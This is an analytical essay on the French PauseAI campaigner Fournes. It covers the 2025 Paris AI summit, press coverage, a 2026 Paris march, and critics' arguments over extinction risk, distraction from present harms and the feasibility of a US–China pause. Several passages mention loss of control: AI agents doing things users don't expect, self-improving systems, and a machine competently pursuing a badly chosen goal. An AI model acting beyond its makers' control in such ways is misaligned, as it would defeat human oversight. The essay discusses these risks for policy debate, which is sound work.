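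PauseAI asked the delegates to work on treaties that would reduce the serious and existential risks of AI and restrain the companies racing to build it. It also wanted them to plan international bodies to enforce those treaties, and to share advice on what each country could do. The announcement describes a pause as PauseAI's own goal but does not list it as a demand. In London, PauseAI's British branch explicitly called for an "AI Pause Treaty", according to Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*.

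PauseAI Global also ran a petition asking the organisers and national delegations to make safety the focus of this summit and future ones. On 4 February, Vinje (2025) thanked the signatories in *Thanks for supporting our petition* and invited them to the protests, but did not say how many people had signed. By then it was too late to change much, because the themes were already public and a leaked draft of the final statement that circulated in the week before the summit contained very little on safety.

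The summit then went almost entirely against PauseAI's demands. About sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that mentioned safety in general terms and imposed no binding obligations on developers. Governments did not agree to negotiate a treaty or create a body that could enforce one. At the earlier Seoul summit, sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, but there was no comparable new commitment in Paris.

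The United States and Britain refused to sign even this declaration. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government complained that the text did too little on global governance and national security. That was closer to PauseAI's criticism, but Britain did not propose a pause either.

France had other priorities. In his speech closing the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) promoted France as a place to build data centres and promised simpler rules. He had just announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. ARTICLE 19's *AI Summit* objected to the uncritical enthusiasm, the flurry of investment announcements and the shift towards deregulation. ARTICLE 19 is a human rights organisation with little interest in superintelligence,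 so disappointment with the summit was not limited to PauseAI's supporters.

It would be unfair to blame Pause IA for the result, since a few volunteers could not have outweighed €109 billion and a new American administration hostile to regulation. The summit was still a good opportunity for them to get noticed, because hundreds of journalists were in Paris looking for people to quote about AI. But they were competing for attention with other critics, such as Hiatus, a French coalition that launched on 7 February to resist the mass deployment of AI (jmfouquer, 2025, *Pour résister à l’IA et son monde !*).

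### The press

PauseAI's claim of about 30 French articles is plausible, but the number is weak evidence of how journalists treated Fournes, since a two-line mention of a protest counts as much as a long investigation. Many of his podcast appearances reportedly passed 100,000 views, though a view doesn't show that someone listened for an hour or agreed with him. The podcast figure is still more impressive, because a long conversation suits an argument with as many steps as his, and few organisations with a hundred paying members reach an audience that size.

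No detailed profile of Fournes in a French newspaper seems to be readily available, nor does an article checking his figures one by one. The most substantial French-language interview with him appeared in Belgium, in Gresea's quarterly. The interviewer let him explain his whole argument and printed his 30% figure for the risk of extinction without asking for a source. Interviewers of technical experts often rely on the guest's credentials in this way, because checking the claims would take days.

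Boero's article on the November 2026 march, on the French technology site Clubic, is ordinary news reporting. The headline calls the route highly symbolic, and the summary gives the date, the two embassies and the demand for a treaty. It presents the event as a march for AI safety, as Pause IA would want, and attributes the demand to the protesters. Fournes does not appear in the headline or the summary, which is unsurprising because by then he had run the international organisation for almost a year.

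*Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?* (Noyon, 2026) gives a better idea of what French journalists think of the subject. Rémi Noyon published the newsletter in September 2026, after a week of much talk about an AI apocalypse and a pause. He describes a familiar sceptical view that fear of superintelligence distracts from a financial bubble, the loss of skills at work, the concentration of wealth and the environmental impact of data centres. He and his colleagues had been joking about whether humanity had a 10% chance of dying before 2030 or a 10% chance of surviving.

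The joke left Noyon doubting whether their scepticism was justified. He compares the argument about AI to one about climate change some ten years earlier, when critics accused people who predicted collapse of dramatising the problem. More measured approaches later took over, but fear of catastrophe returned with talk of tipping points, and he finds it hard to dismiss completely. Noyon is still a sceptic, though a less certain one, and does not endorse a pause. French readers like him are probably the people Fournes most needs to persuade.

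Pause IA can't take much credit for his doubts, however. Noyon links the new interest in a slowdown to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on pacing the development of frontier models. Pause IA had been making a stronger version of that argument in France since 2024, but the idea seems to have become respectable only when the head of a leading AI company took it up.

### Non-violence and the march of November 2026

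PauseAI's ban on violence and property damage also affects how much coverage it can get. In January 2024, two French food activists made headlines around the world by throwing soup at the glass protecting the *Mona Lisa*. Pause IA has ruled out destroying property and prefers to keep the goodwill of politicians, so it has to attract journalists with large crowds or a good symbol. The symbol matters more because Pause IA has never had very large crowds in France.

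L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, an activist events calendar, published the schedule for the march on Saturday 14 November 2026. Protesters would gather near the American embassy at 11:00, walk along the Seine and stop near the Chinese embassy at noon. The march would end at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. The organisers wanted Trump and Xi to use their meeting to stop the AI arms race.

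The route fits Fournes's view that an agreement between these two countries would be enough to impose a pause worldwide. It also avoids blaming only one of them. The calendar listing fits his message less well. It has the tag "#StopIA" and appears under environmental protection and surveillance, next to causes that often oppose technology more broadly. Listings like this make it easier to mistake PauseAI for an anti-technology movement.

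Neither the organisers, the police nor the press seem to have published a turnout figure for the Paris march, and the coverage that is easy to find predates it. The nearest comparison is the London march in February 2026, for which PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and issued a press release the same day. The lack of a similar announcement for Paris might mean that turnout was disappointing, but this is weak evidence, as the organisers may have published their figures somewhere less visible.

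Five days after the march, Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected global regulation of AI while Xi wanted to cooperate on safety. A treaty of the kind Fournes wants needs both governments. Xi's position is some encouragement for Pause IA, although cooperation on safety could mean much less than a halt to development.

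## What his critics dispute

Few of the people who disagree with Fournes have answered him by name. Two exceptions appear in Gresea's issue on AI. The interviewer put several common objections to him, and Hugues Bersini answered a direct question about the pause. The others, including Arthur Mensch of Mistral, criticise the wider belief that AI could wipe out humanity, or the companies that encourage that belief. Their arguments still apply to Fournes, though some apply much more strongly than others.

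### Is talk of extinction a sales pitch?

In June 2026 Mensch accused his American competitors of fear marketing. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for regulation simply to stop other companies from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). He had already called such warnings "mostly distraction tactics" at the New Delhi summit in February.

The suspicion is reasonable, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful, and strict rules are easier for a rich market leader to meet than for a challenger. Anthropic's timing also helped Mensch's case. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) pointed out that the company, then worth $965 billion, suggested a slowdown days after filing to go public.

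Several French journalists have made a broader version of the charge. Benoit (2026), in *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?*, argues that "existential risk" is a deliberately vague idea that attracts investors, lets the AI giants write the rules and hides the energy they use and the jobs they threaten. Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, blames the press for a panic that delights the industry. *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), published in NVO, the magazine of the CGT trade union, goes further and claims that research has repeatedly refuted the theory. This is wrong, because although many researchers think extinction is unlikely, nobody has refuted the possibility. The median AI researcher in the largest survey put the risk at 5%.

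Gresea's interviewer put the charge to Fournes, who replied that the idea of existential risk came from independent researchers, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and not from the companies. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had largely stopped mentioning it about a year and a half earlier because it gave them bad press. He said OpenAI used to tell Congress that AI posed no risk and tell the public that the risk was existential but in good hands. He advised ignoring the companies and reading independent safety research.

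He is right about the origins of the fear. Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded, and Yudkowsky had been writing about the problem for more than a decade by then. But this only answers people who think the companies invented the fear. Mensch objects to how the companies use it now, and they can profit from it even if they didn't invent it.

The claim that the companies had gone quiet was shaky when Fournes made it and plainly out of date within months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had told a conference in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The warnings then came faster:

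- In December 2025 OpenAI described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, as potentially dangerous, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).
- In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay on the "real danger" of civilisation-level damage from superhuman AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).
- On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported. In France, franceinfo's *Anthropic, l'un des fleurons de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) presented this as a proposal to its rivals for a joint pause.
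- In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Loss of control came first in his list of risks.

Fournes was also wrong about Congress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that if AI went wrong, it could go quite wrong.

So Fournes can no longer answer the charge by pointing to the companies' silence. A better answer is that their motives don't settle whether the danger is real. Some of the warnings required little of the companies. Anthropic's June proposal depended on several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreeing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, so it required nothing of the company until they did. Other actions were harder to explain as advertising. Constantin (2026),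 in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reports that in September OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that did not meet its safety standards. An Anthropic researcher also resigned that month, saying that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives".

Mensch's argument changed. Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) reported that Mistral was still accusing some companies on 15 September of using the calls for a slowdown to strengthen their market position. Two weeks later, according to Constantin, Mensch told the American broadcaster CNBC that the safety debate was a cover for some competitors' "negligence". He said that AI agents with many tools can do things their users don't expect, and that companies need systems to contain them.

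The two charges are hard to reconcile. If rivals have been negligent, their models must be able to do real damage, and Mensch's remark about unexpected behaviour is close to the starting point of Fournes's argument. Mensch and Fournes disagree about the remedy. Mensch recommends monitoring, which Mistral provides to its business customers, and has no plans to slow down.

Mensch has an obvious interest in this debate, as Pause IA complained when he sat on the AI Commission. But his point about competition holds even if every warning from Anthropic is sincere. Under Fournes's pause, the leading American companies would keep the best products on the market, and Mistral might never be allowed to train its next model, which it expects to close much of the gap. A pause would also hurt the American companies, since their valuations depend on future models, but it would still favor whoever is ahead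 when it starts. Fournes does not seem to have said how he would deal with that.

A better objection is that the warnings are mistaken. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes the claim that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system, and notes that Anthropic does not consider self-improvement inevitable. This weakens Anthropic's case more than Fournes's. He argues mainly that engineers cannot read what a network has learned and that people are gradually handing over decisions to AI, and neither argument requires AI to rewrite itself.

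### Does it distract from present harms?

The Hiatus coalition includes more than twenty organisations, among them the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, France's main human rights league. Just before the Paris summit, its members argued in Le Monde's *L’intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025) that the disaster is already happening. They did not mention extinction or Pause IA. They said AI consumes more and more minerals, water and energy, intensifies the exploitation of the workers who maintain it, especially in poorer countries, and takes skill and control away from people in jobs from farming to the arts. They also said that its use in public services accompanies austerity.

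The Hiatus coalition wants democratic control of AI and drastic limits on its use. This conflicts with Fournes's proposed pause, which would leave existing systems running. Hiatus also thinks the AI Act was written to promote a growing market, while Fournes supports it as a first step.

Le Mouton numérique, a French collective that studies the politics of technology, gave Gresea a more radical version of this criticism. It argues that relations of domination that already exist under capitalism, rather than AI itself, are what watch people and take their jobs, and that AI entrenches these relations. Its main example is the Caisse d'allocations familiales, the French family benefits agency, which used an algorithm to choose which claimants to investigate. Le Mouton numérique campaigned against the algorithm and then began to doubt its own campaign, because if the courts abolished the algorithm,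 staff could carry out just as many unfair investigations and the press would lose interest in the victims.

Applied to Fournes, this criticism goes deeper than the charge of distraction. His account centres on machines with the wrong goals, which in the collective's view hides the people who decide what the machines are for. He does ask who would control an AGI, and settling that question is one of his conditions for ending the pause. But he treats it mainly as a future problem, although a claimant whose benefits are frozen already faces it.

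Gresea's interviewer asked Fournes whether the focus on extinction distracts from hidden labour, data annotation, environmental costs and surveillance. He replied that too few people are aware of any of the risks, and returned to his argument that regulation comes too late. He said governments should have dealt with deepfakes and current cybersecurity problems three years earlier.

This is a good answer about deepfakes but a poor one about the four harms in the question, none of which Fournes discussed individually. Low pay for the people who label training data is an ordinary labour problem. Governments have long known how to regulate wages, and faster technological change doesn't make that regulation obsolete.

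He is closer to these critics than he appears in the exchange. Elsewhere in the interview he said that older kinds of AI, including recommendation algorithms and scoring systems, should be public, transparent and open to audit. The benefits agency's algorithm is a scoring system, so he and Le Mouton numérique would presumably agree that it should be open to scrutiny, even if the collective would then ask why the agency was investigating so many poor people.

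Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, then rated how much various dangers worried them.

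People worried much more about immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen. The catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of concern and that Fournes is using it up.

The experiments measured what people said they worried about a few minutes after seeing headlines in a survey. They did not test whether the argument holds for what ministers put on an agenda, what editors print or what foundations fund, where time and money are limited. They also took place outside France.

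The Paris summit is a rough test of whether concern about extinction crowds out other concerns. If it did, Hiatus should have benefited when safety slipped down the programme. Instead, investment took safety's place, and both Fournes and Hiatus lost out.

Noyon, the French newsletter writer who began to doubt his own scepticism, offers a useful view of the distraction argument because he has held it himself. He compares himself to the geologists who were slow to accept man-made climate change, partly because their training had taught them to think in long natural cycles. He thinks his amusement at American developers who believe they are making a god in a box might be the same kind of mistake.

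One of Noyon's objections is serious. He says people who warn of extinction tend to give examples in which humans use AI to make existing threats worse, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and then conclude that a sentient superintelligence will take over. Fournes is open to this criticism, because he moves quickly from a cyberattack that people carried out with Claude to AGI as a point of no return. But Noyon makes the last step look stranger than it is. The argument requires only a system that pursues a badly chosen goal very competently, and that system need not be sentient or *choose* to get rid of us.

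Bersini accepts both the danger and much of the charge of hype. He is a computer science professor and co-director of FARI, a Brussels institute that develops AI for the common good. When Gresea asked him about Fournes's demand, he said that he shared the alarm of Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of deep learning, and that the real risk was loss of control. He described this as a kind of "rational bug", in which a machine with a lot of autonomy finds a strategy its makers had not thought of. He didn't say whether he supported a pause. He also accused the big technology companies of exploiting the warnings of famous scientists.

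Bersini works on the small, specialised systems that Fournes would like to see more of. One project with a Walloon grid operator predicts when local solar production will be too high for the network, so people can charge their cars with electricity that would otherwise go to waste. It uses simple algorithms and very little energy. Yet none of FARI's projects has reached the scale in Brussels that he hoped for. The city's transport operator turned down a route planner that combined bikes, scooters and other transport, and public bodies tend to use Microsoft's Copilot because they already have Microsoft licences. Fournes assumes a pause would redirect research towards specialised AI, but Bersini's experience suggests that someone would also have to persuade public bodies to use it.

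### Could a pause work, and who would gain?

Fournes's plan depends on a deal between the United States and China, which he told Gresea he thought was possible. In his view, China already understands the risks better, because several AI researchers hold important government posts there and push for a treaty. China is also behind, so it has an interest in stopping the race. The United States still believes that getting to superintelligence first would be a strategic advantage, but Fournes thinks American leaders would change their minds if they understood that humanity would probably not survive an unaligned superintelligence.

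If China has reason to want a pause because it is behind, the United States has reason to refuse one because it is ahead. A pause therefore depends on convincing the American government that winning is dangerous, and Trump's rejection of global regulation around the time of his meeting with Xi suggests that it was not convinced. The United Nations appealed for a safety framework that autumn, but the appeal was not binding.

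Noyon mocks this weak point by describing the AI Futures Project's detailed plan for a slowdown. The former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo leads the project, a forecasting group. In the plan, China and the United States agree in 2029 to avoid a race, because the American president has an epiphany. They disclose their computing power to each other, pause training new models and accept random inspections of data centres. Later they build new data centres within range of each other's missiles, the Chinese ones in Canada and the American ones in Mongolia, so that each country could destroy the other's centres if the other cheated.

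It does sound like science fiction, but the inspections are more plausible than the epiphany. Only a few companies supply the most advanced chips, and large data centres are visible from space. Scientific American, however, argues that the scale of this infrastructure makes a slowdown harder to monitor. A data centre's size probably helps inspectors find it but makes it harder to know what is running inside. A treaty would have to solve that problem, and Fournes has said little about how.

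Amodei accepts much more of the reasoning behind the AI race than Fournes does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warned that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers, and he proposed slower progress that would "still seem fast". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, set out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. The company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, while smaller-scale research continued.

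The AI Futures Project estimated in December that this six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, at most about 7% of the delay's length. The estimate comes from a model, but a small effect is easy to believe because Anthropic's competitors and its own smaller experiments kept going. This supports Fournes's view that companies can't solve the problem individually. The estimate doesn't measure how long a binding agreement between governments would postpone those capabilities.

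Even a pause that worked might leave power in fewer hands. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself, particularly when Amodei's company is winning the race. Fournes also objects that a handful of companies now make decisions that belong to society. But his alternative gives the decisive role to two governments, which is not obviously more democratic for a French citizen.

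France experienced that dependence in 2026. In May, Mensch warned the National Assembly that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a "vassal state", according to Fortune (2026). A month later, the American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council noted that the government had suspended access without warning, on national security grounds, and called for an open form of European digital autonomy. The cut-off was temporary, but under a US-China pause Europe would have to give up building general models as strong as those it had lost access to.

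Open models are the usual answer to this problem. Anyone can download one and run it on their own machines, so no foreign government or supplier can take it away. Mensch also warns companies that closed providers keep their data and compete with them, though Stan (2026) observes in *Mistral CEO* that this advice leads customers to Mistral. Gresea's interviewer, who had no product to sell, asked Fournes why he didn't prefer open models, public ownership of infrastructure and workers' control over how AI is used.

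Fournes agreed about control over use. He also supports open release as long as a model poses no catastrophic risk. He compares releasing a model that does pose such a risk to publishing the plans for a nuclear bomb, and he rejects the argument that a model is only a tool and its users are responsible for what they do with it. Open models are both attractive and dangerous because nobody can withdraw them after release. A model that Washington can't withdraw from a French hospital can't be withdrawn from a criminal either, so the emergency recall that Fournes wants would be useless.

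The disagreement is mostly about when a model becomes too dangerous to release, and Fournes may have set that point too early. He said in late 2025 that the newest programming models would already create catastrophic cybersecurity risks if they were open. Open models tend to trail the best closed ones by months, so a year later people could probably download something about as capable. No attack seems to have come near his threshold for a catastrophe. A year is a short test, and attackers may still be learning. But governments would need a better way to set the limit than the judgment of campaigners or of companies that sell closed models.
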